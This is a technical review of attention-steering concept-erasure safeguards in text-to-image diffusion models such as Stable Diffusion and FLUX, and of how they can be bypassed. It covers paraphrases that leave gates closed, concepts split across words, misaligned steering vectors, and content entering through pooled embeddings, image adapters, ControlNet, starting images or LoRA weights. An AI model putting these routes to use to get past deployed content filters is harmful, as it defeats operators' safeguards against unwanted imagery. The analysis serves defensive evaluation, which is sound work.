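# Can attention steering in image-generating diffusion models be bypassed by adversarial prompts or adapters?

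## How does a prompt shape the image, and where does attention come in?

Attention steering is a safeguard for text-to-image diffusion models, which generate pictures from written prompts. It is meant to keep unwanted content, such as nudity, violence or a particular artist's style, out of the picture by changing the model's attention activations during generation. These activations determine how much each word of the prompt influences each region of the image. Steering does not change the model's trained weights.

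Such safeguards are needed largely because of the training data. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most research in this area, was trained on a subset of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion's developers kept images in the training data that LAION's creators had flagged as possibly inappropriate.

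Researchers call any method meant to stop a model from generating a chosen concept *concept erasure*. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods into fine-tuning, which retrains some weights; closed-form editing, which calculates a weight change directly; and inference-time intervention, which acts while the model runs. Attention steering belongs to the third group. Whether it can be bypassed depends first on what passes through the attention layers, because an intervention on attention can act only on that.

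### From noise to picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process out of pixel space to save computation. In their design, which became Stable Diffusion, an autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. A 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid. All the denoising happens on this grid, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

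Stable Diffusion versions up to SDXL use noise prediction, which mixes known noise ε into a latent and trains the network to estimate ε from the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, which trains the network to predict a velocity instead, the direction in which the latent should move to get from noise to image. The most common version, rectified flow, connects the clean latent x₀ to the noise ε by a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where t runs from 0 to 1. The difference matters little for a defence, because under both methods the network runs a few dozen times per image and the prompt influences every run.

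Most systems also amplify the text's influence through *classifier-free guidance*. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(z_t) + s · (ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t))

Here c is the encoded prompt and s is the guidance scale, usually around 7 or 8 for Stable Diffusion. The formula works against any safeguard that weakens a concept without removing it, because any trace of the concept left in the prompted prediction is multiplied by s along with everything else.

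### What attention computes

Before generation begins, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. The network holds the latent as a set of image patches, each with a vector of its own. Attention is the operation that moves information from one set of vectors to another:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

In attention from image patches to prompt tokens, learned matrices produce the queries Q from the patches and the keys K and values V from the tokens. Multiplying a patch's query by a token's key gives a score for the token's relevance to the patch. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted average of the tokens' values.

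Suppose a patch scores 2 for "fox", 1 for "snow" and 0 for "red". The softmax turns these scores into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the patch draws mostly on "fox". If a safeguard blanks out "fox" before the softmax, the other two weights rise to 73% and 27%, which still total 100%. Blanking the token may also leave traces of the fox, because text encoders produce contextual vectors, and the one for "snow" may carry some information from neighboring words.

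A defence can therefore change the weights or the output. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) changes the weights, while *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a concept's direction from the output.

### Cross-attention and joint attention

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then expands it again. Text influences the image through cross-attention layers, where image regions receive information from the prompt. Every cross-attention layer uses the same encoded prompt, which the image does not alter. Image regions exchange information with one another in separate self-attention layers.

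FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is a 12-billion-parameter transformer rather than a U-Net. The company published no technical description, so *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from the source code. FLUX uses joint attention, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) introduced with Stable Diffusion 3. The model joins text and image tokens into one sequence, so that K = [K_text; K_image] and V = [V_text; V_image], and every token attends to every other. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides this attention into four kinds: image tokens attending to text, image to image, text to image and text to text. Most current leading models use joint attention, according to *TIDE* (2026).

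This affects steering in two ways. First, the text tokens no longer stay fixed. By the middle of the network, text and image tokens have absorbed information from each other, so a concept can be represented in more places. Second, text and image tokens now share a single softmax, so reducing the weight on a text token shifts some of it to image tokens that may already depict the same concept.

FLUX also changes its layout partway through. In the first 19 of its 57 blocks, which are double-stream, text and image have separate weights and, as *DifFRACT* (2026) describes them, interact only through joint attention. In the remaining 38, which are single-stream, text and image tokens share weights. *SHIFT* (2026), a steering method for FLUX, acts mainly in the double-stream blocks, where text and image are still easy to tell apart.

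### Six ways in

The prompt's tokens are only one way for content to get into an image.

| Route | Where the content enters | What an intervention on text attention does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | Cross-attention or joint attention | Acts on it directly |
| Pooled text embedding | Scaling and shifting inside many layers | Misses the entry point |
| Image prompt | Usually extra attention layers | Misses it unless it also covers those layers or their output |
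| Structural control signal | Features added to the network's own | Misses the entry point |
| Starting image | The latent, before the first step | Misses the entry point |
| Weights | Every layer they belong to | Still runs, but on altered activations |

An intervention on attention that misses the point where a concept enters may still have some effect. Content from a starting image shapes the patches' queries, so the intervention may respond to it later, but only indirectly, through image features that did not come from any word in the prompt.

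The *pooled text embedding* is a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. FLUX combines it with the step number and uses the result to scale and shift the activations in its layers. SDXL also conditions on a pooled embedding, in addition to cross-attention, as Podell, English and colleagues (2023) describe in *SDXL*. Gaintseva and colleagues justify steering cross-attention on the ground that prompt information enters a diffusion model only there, which is true of Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not of SDXL, one of the models they test.

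A ten-token prompt seems able to convey its subject through the pooled embedding alone, without any attention to its individual words. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) tested FLUX schnell, the fast version of the model, on 1,000 short prompts (10 tokens) and 1,000 long ones (77 tokens). It measured the match between text and picture with CLIP score, where higher is better. Removing the pooled embedding barely changed the score on long prompts, from 33.1 to 32.8, but lowered it from 30.1 to 29.0 on short ones. The reverse test matters more for a safeguard that steers attention, because short prompts still scored 28.9 with only the pooled embedding left. CLIP score may overstate this result, since the pooled embedding itself comes from CLIP, and ImageReward, a score modelled on human preferences, dropped much further,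 from 6.2 to 1.5. The prompts came from an ordinary image-quality set, so the results are evidence that the pooled embedding can carry a subject, but they don't show that it can be used to bypass a safeguard. Its role also varies by model. It had no measurable effect in HiDream-Fast, and COSMOS doesn't have a pooled embedding.

An *image-prompt adapter* lets a picture serve as a prompt. (An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what a model generates or what inputs it accepts.) The best-known design comes from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*. They place a second cross-attention layer beside each existing one and add the two results:

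Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V + softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) V′

The queries are the same in both terms, but K′ and V′ come from the picture. With about 22 million new parameters, this design matched fully retrained image-prompt models. A safeguard that edits only the first term leaves the second unchanged, whereas one that edits the sum can at least act on both. FLUX's official Redux tool instead maps the picture into the same space as the text tokens, so the picture goes through joint attention as text does.

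Structural control signals are outlines, depth maps or body poses that fix the layout of an image. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, an adapter that lets Stable Diffusion follow these signals. ControlNet copies the first half of the U-Net, trains the copy to read the signal, and adds the copy's output to the features that the second half receives. During training, the researchers replaced half of the prompts with empty strings so that the model would learn to recognise content from the signal alone. The trained ControlNet produces coherent pictures of whatever the outline shows even with no prompt, and without a prompt there is no word for the concept whose attention could be suppressed.

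A starting image influences the result more simply. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to an existing picture and has the model denoise it, which keeps the broad content and makes the rest realistic. Adding less noise preserves more of the original.

### Changing the weights with LoRA

The most common way for users to alter the weights is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it as a cheap way to retrain large language models, and image-model users took it up. The method freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

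W_active = W + αBA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The factor α sets the adapter's strength, and setting it to 0 restores the original model.

FLUX gives every token 3,072 features, so a square matrix of that width has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 parameters. A rank-32 LoRA for that matrix needs 32 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 196,608 parameters, about 2% as many. Azam and colleagues tested their defence on FLUX.1-dev against a rank-32 adapter made to bring unsafe content back. The adapter has 200 million parameters, under 2% of the whole model.

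LoRA can alter the attention computation that steering relies on. Hu and colleagues applied it only to the attention matrices, which produce queries, keys and values. They also point out that the user can add BA to W once and store the sum. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed, so the adapter can't be detected from the running model's structure.

### Who can use which route

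Researchers usually divide attackers into two groups. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only the model's outputs, and a white-box attacker as one who knows its architecture and parameters. A finer scale of access is more useful for attention steering.

1. Typing prompts. The user sends words to a hosted service and receives pictures. FLUX.1 pro is available only on such terms. Content can enter through the prompt tokens and, where the model has one, the pooled embedding.
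2. Supplying embeddings or images. The service also accepts reference pictures, control signals or raw text vectors, including vectors that no typed sentence would produce.
3. Loading adapters. The operator still runs the model and its safeguards, but the user can add a LoRA or an image-prompt adapter.
4. Holding the weights. FLUX.1 dev and schnell are free to download. Their users run the code themselves and can delete any safeguard that lives in it.

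At the fourth level, attention steering can almost certainly be bypassed, as can every other inference-time defence. Stable Diffusion shipped with a classifier that withholds inappropriate images, but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website already generating such images with no apparent restriction. The levels also overlap in practice, because someone who can only type prompts into a service may have their own copy of the same open model to study.

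### How tests keep score

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of generated images in which a detector still finds the blocked concept, so a lower rate means a better defence. Many tests draw on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues released with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Many of these prompts look harmless but still produce inappropriate images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts in images. Q16, from *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022), flags a broader range of images that people might find offensive or threatening. It adapts CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and its best version agreed with human moral ratings on 96% of the test images.

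## How does attention steering suppress a concept, and where could it fail?

CASteer (Gaintseva et al., ICLR 2026) is a good method to analyze because nearly all of it fits in one line of algebra. It computes a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. During generation, it subtracts this vector from each image patch's activations, in proportion to how much of the vector they already contain.

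### Building a steering vector

The vector comes from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues took 50 categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and wrote each with and without the character, such as "junco" (a small bird) and "junco, with Snoopy". For nudity and other concepts that involve people, they combined 15 subjects with 14 settings to get 210 pairs. Both prompts in a pair start from the same random noise, so most of the difference between the two images should come from the concept.

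While the model draws these pictures, the researchers record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. They average the outputs over all patches and all pairs, which gives one mean for the prompts with the concept, c̄₊, and one for the prompts without it, c̄₋. The steering vector is the difference, scaled to length 1:

s = (c̄₊ − c̄₋) / ‖c̄₊ − c̄₋‖

Each layer has its own s, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 each step does too. The paper's printed formula divides by the squared length, which doesn't give a unit vector. This looks like a mistake, because the rest of the method assumes s has length 1. Used as printed, the formula would make the steering strength vary from layer to layer for no stated reason.

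Computing the vectors takes little compute. For SDXL, the researchers took them from SDXL-Turbo, a faster version that generates an image in a single step, and reused each layer's vector at all 30 steps of the full model. Computing vectors from 50 pairs took about seven minutes on one GPU. Results for Snoopy were stable across three separate sets of prompts, and using more than 50 pairs changed them little.

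Steering vectors don't completely isolate the target concept, though. In one experiment, researchers replaced all the cross-attention outputs with steering vectors, so the model received nothing else from the prompt. The vector for "hat" produced girls wearing hats, even though it came from pairs such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", where the subtraction should have cancelled the girl.

### Subtracting it

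Let c be the cross-attention output at one patch. CASteer replaces it with

c′ = c − β⟨s, c⟩s

where ⟨s, c⟩ is the dot product, here the length of c's shadow on s, and β sets the strength. The dot product serves as an estimate of how much of the concept the patch contains. In an SDXL layer that the researchers plotted at the first denoising step, it was high in the patches where Snoopy would appear and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu and of a dog.

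In a two-dimensional example with s = (1, 0) and c = (3, 4), the 3 is the amount of the concept and the 4 stands for everything else in the patch. Steering with β = 1 removes the concept's component exactly, giving (0, 4), while β = 2 reverses its sign, giving (−3, 4).

The subtraction needs to be proportional to suppress a concept well. When Gaintseva and colleagues instead subtracted a fixed amount from every patch, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell only from 78.5 to 72.7 at the stronger of two settings. Proportional subtraction lowered it to 45.8 and also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less.

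All the main experiments use β = 2, although β = 1 already brings the component along s to zero. Detection results support this choice better than the researchers' geometric argument does. On SDXL, a detector found 282 exposed body parts in the unsteered images, 86 with β = 1 and 27 with β = 2. The researchers argue that β = 2 keeps the rest of the information in c intact because it reflects c across the plane at right angles to s, which preserves its length. However, the part of c at right angles to s is unchanged whatever β is, so only the preserved length is special to β = 2. For example, if the first number is the component along s, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) with β = 1 and (−3, 4) with β = 2. The second number is 4 in every case, but the length drops from 5 to 4 with β = 1 and stays at 5 with β = 2.

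A reflection has a side effect on patches that point away from the concept. If c = (−3, 4), then β = 2 turns it into (3, 4), which puts the concept into a patch that had none. CASteer's optional *clipping* prevents this by acting only where the dot product is positive:

c′ = c − max(β⟨s, c⟩, 0)s

Clipping is a simple gate, a test that decides whether an intervention acts on a given prompt, step or image region. It matters more as β grows. On SANA, another text-to-image model with cross-attention, raising β from 2 to 4 without clipping increased the number of detected body parts from 9 to 21. With clipping, the number stayed at 2. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that the flipped patches caused the increase, which is consistent with the algebra.

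How well steering suppresses a concept also depends on which layers are steered. Steering any single cross-attention layer of SDXL had a negligible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style, but it left Snoopy's CLIP score at 57.2, compared with 48.7 when every layer was steered and 74.3 with no steering. A character's shape seems to depend on earlier layers that aren't needed to produce a style.

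### Folding the subtraction into the weights

Without clipping, the whole operation is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, I − βssᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The last operation in a cross-attention layer of SDXL or SANA is also a matrix multiplication, by some matrix W. The two can therefore merge:

W_steered = (I − βssᵀ)W

The new matrix has the same size as W, so steering adds no extra time. This works only if one vector suits every denoising step, because the weights don't change between steps. Clipping is also impossible with this method, because a fixed matrix can't apply a correction to some patches and skip others.

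Folding the steering into the weights moves CASteer from inference-time intervention to closed-form editing in Kim and Qi's classification, and leaves no separate safety code for a user to delete. However, the concept may still be in the weights. The CASteer paper gives the folded formula for β = 1, which removes the component along s. At β = 2, the matrix is a reflection, which keeps the component but reverses its sign.

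### Steering the values instead

CASteer acts on the output of cross-attention, after each patch has combined information from all the words. A second group of methods acts one stage earlier, on the value vectors that the words contribute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, AdaVD, in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*. They chose values because earlier work had found that keys mostly determine where things appear in an image and values determine what they look like.

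AdaVD needs no example images. It passes the name of the unwanted concept through the text encoder and the layer's own value matrix, which gives a target vector t. For a name of several tokens it uses only the last one, because CLIP's text encoder lets each token absorb information from those before it, so that "Gogh" already carries "Van". AdaVD then removes the part of each prompt token's value v that lies along t:

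v′ = v − δ (⟨t, v⟩ / ⟨t, t⟩) t

Dividing by ⟨t, t⟩ has the same effect as scaling s to length 1. The factor δ is a gate that depends on the cosine between t and v. This cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used for characters, artists and celebrities, δ rises from almost 0 to almost 2 in a narrow band around a cosine of 0.93. At the upper end of δ's range, AdaVD performs a reflection, as CASteer does at β = 2.

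Subtracting the whole of t can remove too much, because the vector for Snoopy also contains whatever Snoopy has in common with other cartoon characters. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, address this with CARE, published in July 2026. They choose a few concepts to keep, usually six, and collect their value vectors as the rows of a matrix B. From these they calculate a new direction:

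d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

M is the number of kept concepts, and γ is a positive number that controls how strongly to protect them. The matrix BᵀB/M, which the paper calls a covariance, is large in directions that the kept concepts use heavily. Multiplying t by the inverse therefore shrinks its components in those directions relative to the others. CARE then subtracts along d, whereas AdaVD subtracts along t.

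For example, suppose t = (1, 1), where the first number is specific to Snoopy and the second is general cartoon structure, and the only kept concept is (0, 1). With γ = 0.5, d points along (1, 1/3). If a word's value is exactly (1, 1) and δ = 1, AdaVD reduces it to (0, 0), while CARE reduces it to (−0.2, 0.6), which keeps 60% of the cartoon structure. As γ grows very large, d approaches the direction of t and CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches 0, d approaches the direction of (1, 0) and CARE leaves the shared part unchanged.

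Upman and colleagues found that protecting other concepts too strongly can prevent erasure. When they tried to erase Bruce Lee, the CLIP score fell to 17.2 at γ = 0.2 but was 30.0 at γ = 0.1, about the same as with no erasure. They describe γ as a way to adjust the balance between erasing and preserving, but the effect changed sharply between those two settings. The score also rose, to 22.9, when the kept concepts were closely related to the target.

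*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* presents a method for FLUX.1-dev that adds an extra key, the eraser key, to the keys of the prompt's tokens instead of subtracting a direction. Training on ten images adjusts the eraser key until it draws the image patches' attention away from the concept's token. During generation, the method pairs this key with a harmless value, such as the value for "person" when the concept is Spiderman. The defender therefore chooses what replaces the concept, whereas blanking a word, as in Section 1's fox example, shifts its attention to the remaining words.

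The subtraction methods all depend on the same three conditions, and a bypass is possible if any one of them fails. The gate has to open when the concept is present, the subtracted direction has to roughly match the concept's direction, and the concept has to pass through the layers that the method edits.

### The gate stays closed

AdaVD's gate is the easiest to examine, because Wang and colleagues give its formula and settings. These are the values it produces:

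| Cosine between word and target | Angle | Gate value δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 2.00 |
| 0.96 | 16° | 1.91 |
| 0.93 | 22° | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 49° | Practically 0 |

Wang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.65 between Mickey and the target concept, Snoopy. At that similarity, AdaVD's gate does not suppress Mickey, as intended. But the calculation cannot distinguish a different character from a different description of Snoopy, so a paraphrase of Snoopy with the same cosine would also escape suppression. The researchers encountered a form of this problem with nudity, which they found harder to erase than characters or artists because it has many synonyms and prompts often imply it without naming it. Lowering the threshold would catch more paraphrases, but in their tests it also began to degrade images of Mickey.

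A concept can also be spread over several words, none of which triggers the gate. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and two words have the values (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each has a cosine of 0.6 with the target, so AdaVD does not suppress either. A patch that gives them equal weight receives their average, (0.6, 0), which points exactly in the target's direction. CASteer would catch this case because it acts after the averaging. Real text encoders may reduce this problem by gathering the meaning of a phrase into one of its later tokens, but that token's value may still be more than 22 degrees from the target.

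CARE has the same weakness. It changes the direction of the subtraction, but its gate still uses the same formula to compare each word with the original t. Upman and colleagues' tests with characters, artists and celebrities measure how well CARE erases a named concept and how much else it disturbs, but not how well it resists evasion.

CASteer's clipping lets steering happen far more easily, since any positive dot product is enough. But zero isn't necessarily the dividing line between "concept absent" and "concept present", because the steering vector s is a difference between two averages, while the dot product uses the raw activation. Suppose that in some layer, patches without the concept typically have a component of −5 along s and patches with it have −2. The difference is +3, so s points the right way, but both dot products are negative and clipping leaves both kinds of patch unchanged.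 Other content in a patch could have the same effect by pushing a positive dot product below zero. CASteer's strong results on standard prompts suggest that such layers are uncommon or that other layers make up for them, but those results may not hold for prompts tuned against the defence.

### The correction misses

Now suppose the gate opens, but the prompt expresses the concept along a different unit vector, k, at an angle θ to s. If the patch contains an amount a of the concept and nothing else, then c = ak, and the calculation goes as follows.

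1. The dot product detects only part of the concept: ⟨s, c⟩ = a cos θ.
2. CASteer subtracts β times that amount along s, so c′ = ak − βa cos θ · s.
3. Only part of what it subtracts lies along k, because ⟨k, s⟩ = cos θ. The amount of the concept left is therefore ⟨k, c′⟩ = a − βa cos² θ.

The share that remains along the concept's own direction is

1 − β cos² θ

The cosine appears twice because a wrong direction costs the defence twice, once in estimating the concept and once in removing it.

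| Angle θ | Left at β = 1 | Left at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −1.00 |
| 30° | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 75° | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 60 degrees, β = 1 leaves three quarters of the concept in place and β = 2 leaves half. Removing the concept completely at an angle θ takes β = 1/cos² θ, which is 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 75. At 90 degrees no value of β has any effect, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

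This is a linear illustration. A real model repeats the correction at many layers and steps, with nonlinear operations in between, so the image does not change in proportion to the activation. With half of the activation left, the model might still produce a complete Snoopy, or only a white dog. Classifier-free guidance makes the complete Snoopy more likely by amplifying what is left. The angle is also hard to measure for a real prompt, because that would require knowing k independently of the examples that produced s.

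Some indirect evidence suggests that θ is well above zero even for ordinary prompts. If the concept always lay exactly along s and entered only through cross-attention, β = 1 would remove it and β = 2 would remove nothing more. But on SDXL, β = 2 cut the number of detected body parts from 86 to 27. A misaligned vector would explain this, since at 45 degrees β = 1 leaves half of the concept and β = 2 leaves none. However, the extra subtraction may have offset content from SDXL's pooled text embedding, which cross-attention steering doesn't change, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

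Using one vector to suppress several concepts widens the angle between that vector and each concept. In their test on all seven categories of inappropriate content in I2P, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged seven steering vectors, one each for hate, violence, self-harm and so on. If those vectors were all perpendicular, their average would be 68 degrees from each, and β = 2 would leave 71% of any one concept. The share left is probably smaller in practice, since the categories overlap. The researchers expect averaging to work poorly for unrelated concepts such as Snoopy and nudity, so they make those vectors perpendicular and apply them in turn. This performed about as well as erasing each concept separately.

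CARE deliberately uses a direction that differs from the target's. In the earlier example, d = (1, 1/3) is 27 degrees away from t = (1, 1), so at δ = 1 a fifth of the original target remains. If the remainder is general cartoon structure, it is harmless unless the prompt can rebuild the character from it. Upman and colleagues prove that in the strictest form of CARE, any value vector made up entirely of kept concepts passes through unchanged. They present this as a guarantee for the concepts a defender wants to keep, but it also applies to a prompt that describes the forbidden concept in terms of permitted ones.

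They also prove that the subtraction is the smallest change to a vector that removes a given amount along the chosen direction. This is good for image quality but leaves no safety margin, because the method removes only what the defender anticipated when choosing the direction.

### The content comes in elsewhere

Even a perfect gate and a perfect direction can't suppress a concept that never passes through the layers the method edits. The concept can enter by other routes, such as image prompts, starting images and altered weights (Section 1). In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, cross-attention outputs a weighted blend of the tokens' values, and a patch's own content influences the weights but adds nothing else to the blend. If no token carries the concept, the blend doesn't either, so its dot product with s can stay small even when the latent plainly shows the forbidden subject.

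Unlike cross-attention, joint attention also takes values from image tokens, so a method that steered its output could in principle detect content that came from the image. However, it would need steering vectors built for that purpose, and Gaintseva and colleagues say they have not evaluated architectures without cross-attention.

Their paper includes a theorem showing that, for small changes, the best direct edit of a given size to the outputs of cross-attention is at least as good as the best edit made through the text embeddings that feed into it. Shifting the embeddings by δe shifts the outputs by Gδe, where G is a matrix of derivatives. Usually only some of the possible changes to the outputs have this form, whereas a direct edit can make any of them. The proof is sound, but it concerns the best possible edit, and subtracting along s may be far from that. It also assumes that the cross-attention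 outputs alone determine how much of the concept appears in the picture, which is false when content enters by another route.

An attack success rate counts all of these failures alike, although they need different repairs. Lowering the threshold may fix a closed gate but won't correct a wrong direction. Better example prompts may improve the direction, but they don't help when the concept comes from a starting image. An operator could learn more by recording the size of the correction at each patch. If the corrections are large and the concept still appears, the direction is probably wrong. If they are close to zero, the gate stayed closed or the concept came in elsewhere, and rerunning the request with an empty prompt can help to tell which. If the forbidden subject still appears, the prompt didn't introduce it.

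## Do reworded or indirect prompts get through?

An indirect prompt evokes a concept without naming it, and an ordinary user may write one by accident. An adversarial prompt comes from a search that keeps changing the wording until the blocked concept appears. Papers sometimes call both kinds "adversarial", even though a defence can do well on indirect prompts and badly on adversarial ones.

Gaintseva and colleagues write that their test data for CASteer contain "specially selected adversarial nudity prompts", meaning prompts that express nudity implicitly. The I2P prompts are often implicit, but nobody tuned them against CASteer, because Schramowski and colleagues collected them from real users three years before it appeared. Results on I2P are therefore good evidence of how CASteer handles ordinary wording. They are weaker evidence of how it handles a person who sees a blocked picture,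 rewords the prompt by hand and tries again, and no evidence of how it handles optimised prompts (Section 4).

### Catching a paraphrase

A word list stops a prompt only if the prompt contains a listed word. CASteer instead measures the output of the cross-attention layers. If an indirect prompt makes Stable Diffusion draw Mickey Mouse, those layers must have passed on enough information to draw him. That information may lie along the same direction as when the prompt names him, and then CASteer subtracts it in the same way. But the layers might also pass on "mouse" and "theme park" separately, and the model might combine them into Mickey only later. Then no single cross-attention output would closely match the Mickey direction, and the subtraction would not remove him.

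Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, tested whether cross-attention activations identify a concept across different wordings better than text embeddings do. They built two classifiers from six short prompts that named an artist, character or celebrity, with nine similar concepts as counterexamples. One classifier used the text encoder's embeddings, and the other used cross-attention activations recorded during image generation. They then tested both classifiers on longer and more varied prompts about the same concept.

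With six vectors per concept each, the text classifier recognised 12.0% of these prompts and the activation classifier 64.3%. Increasing the number of activation vectors to 600 raised the activation classifier's rate only to 65.8%, so the gap doesn't come from having more data.

This supports the case for steering activations, with some reservations. The activation classifier still missed about a third of the prompts. The researchers also report only how many of the relevant prompts it recognised, not how often it would mistake Mario for Pikachu, so a classifier that accepted more prompts of every kind would score higher. The sample prompts in the paper still name the character, so the experiment mostly tests longer wording, which is easier to catch than a description without the name.

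### A character without a name

Gaintseva and colleagues did test descriptions with no name, in a comparison with SPM. SPM is an adapter that Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, train to erase a single concept. Its strength on a given prompt depends on the prompt's text:

γ = max(s_f, s_t)

Here s_f is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name in CLIP's text space, and s_t is the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues added s_t because s_f can be low even when the prompt contains the name. For example, a sentence about a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" scored only 0.46 against "Van Gogh". The shared tokens raise γ to 1 there, but an indirect prompt usually shares no tokens with the name, so SPM relies on s_f alone. The adapter's training may make this worse, because it teaches the model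 to leave unrelated concepts unchanged, and an indirect description may count as unrelated.

The user study tested both methods on erasing Mickey Mouse. Evaluators saw pairs of images, one from each method, and either chose the image with less of Mickey in it or answered that both methods had removed him completely. One round used prompts that named Mickey, and another used prompts that identified him only through his connection with Disney. Evaluators made 185 judgments in each round.

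| Prompts | CASteer better | SPM better | Both removed him completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named Mickey | 58.38% | 4.86% | 36.76% |
| Described him indirectly | 84.32% | 2.17% | 13.51% |

CASteer's lead over SPM grew when the prompts didn't name Mickey, as SPM's formula would predict. But the 84.32% measures how often evaluators chose CASteer's image over SPM's, not how often CASteer removed Mickey. An evaluator would choose CASteer's image even if Mickey were still recognisable in it, as long as SPM's image showed more of him, and could not answer that both methods had failed.

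The indirect round also used only two prompts. The researchers generated 100 images from them and showed each evaluator 20 pairs. Because all 185 judgments are about the same two phrasings, they give little idea of how CASteer would handle other indirect prompts. The paper also shows examples from four more indirect prompts, about Mickey, Pikachu and an actor, with eight pictures for each method but no counts.

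### Nudity compared with broader harms

I2P is a much larger test. Gaintseva and colleagues used it in two ways. They first steered against nudity and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found. They then steered against all seven harm categories at once, using the averaged vector from Section 2, and measured the share of images that Q16 flagged. These are the results with clipping:

| Model | Body parts found by NudeNet | Images flagged by Q16 |
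|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 → 7 | 48.9% → 25.58% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 485 → 9 | 47.6% → 35.4% |
| SDXL | 282 → 26 | 41.97% → 26.6% |
| SANA | 91 → 2 | 46.1% → 30.5% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, steering cut the number of detected body parts by 99% but the number of flagged images by only about half. More than half of the original 646 nudity detections were feet, bellies and armpits, which also appear in ordinary beach photos, but the more explicit detections also fell sharply, from 304 to 7.

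In the broader test, the share of flagged images fell from 60.2% to 20.73% for sexual content, but only from 44.2% to 29.0% for hate and from 37.5% to 25.61% for harassment.

A narrow visual concept is probably easier to steer because it changes different pictures in similar ways. Adding "nudity" to a prompt about two women on a beach has much the same effect as adding it to one about a man on the street. Adding "hate" to the same prompts might produce angry faces, dark colours or no consistent change. A vector built from such pictures may have little in common with a hateful slogan or symbol, and averaging the vectors makes the match worse.

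The detector may also explain part of the difference, because Q16 classifies the whole picture, which can still look menacing after the steered concept has gone. The two tests use different vectors, concepts and detectors, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Results for Receler, an earlier method that trains small eraser modules, suggest that the broader test is hard for other methods too. Receler left 115 body parts in the nudity test, compared with 7 for CASteer, but in the broader test 27.0% of its images were flagged, almost the same as for CASteer.

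### Varied prompts and optimised prompts

Moon and colleagues used their finding about activations to build PURE, an erasure method for Stable Diffusion 1.5. PURE edits the weights once, so it isn't strictly attention steering, but like CASteer, it takes its directions from cross-attention activations.

1. The researchers run the model on prompts that name the unwanted concept and record the output of every cross-attention layer over ten denoising steps, averaged over the image.
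2. In each layer, they keep the strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of the variance. The matrix P_F projects a vector onto these directions.
3. They do the same for similar concepts that the model should keep, which gives P_R.
4. They multiply the weights that produce keys and values by E = I − P_F(I − P_R).

Suppose the first number in a vector is specific to Pikachu, the second is shared by Pikachu and Mario, and the third is unrelated to both. If Mario is on the list of concepts to keep, E turns (3, 4, 5) into (0, 4, 5).

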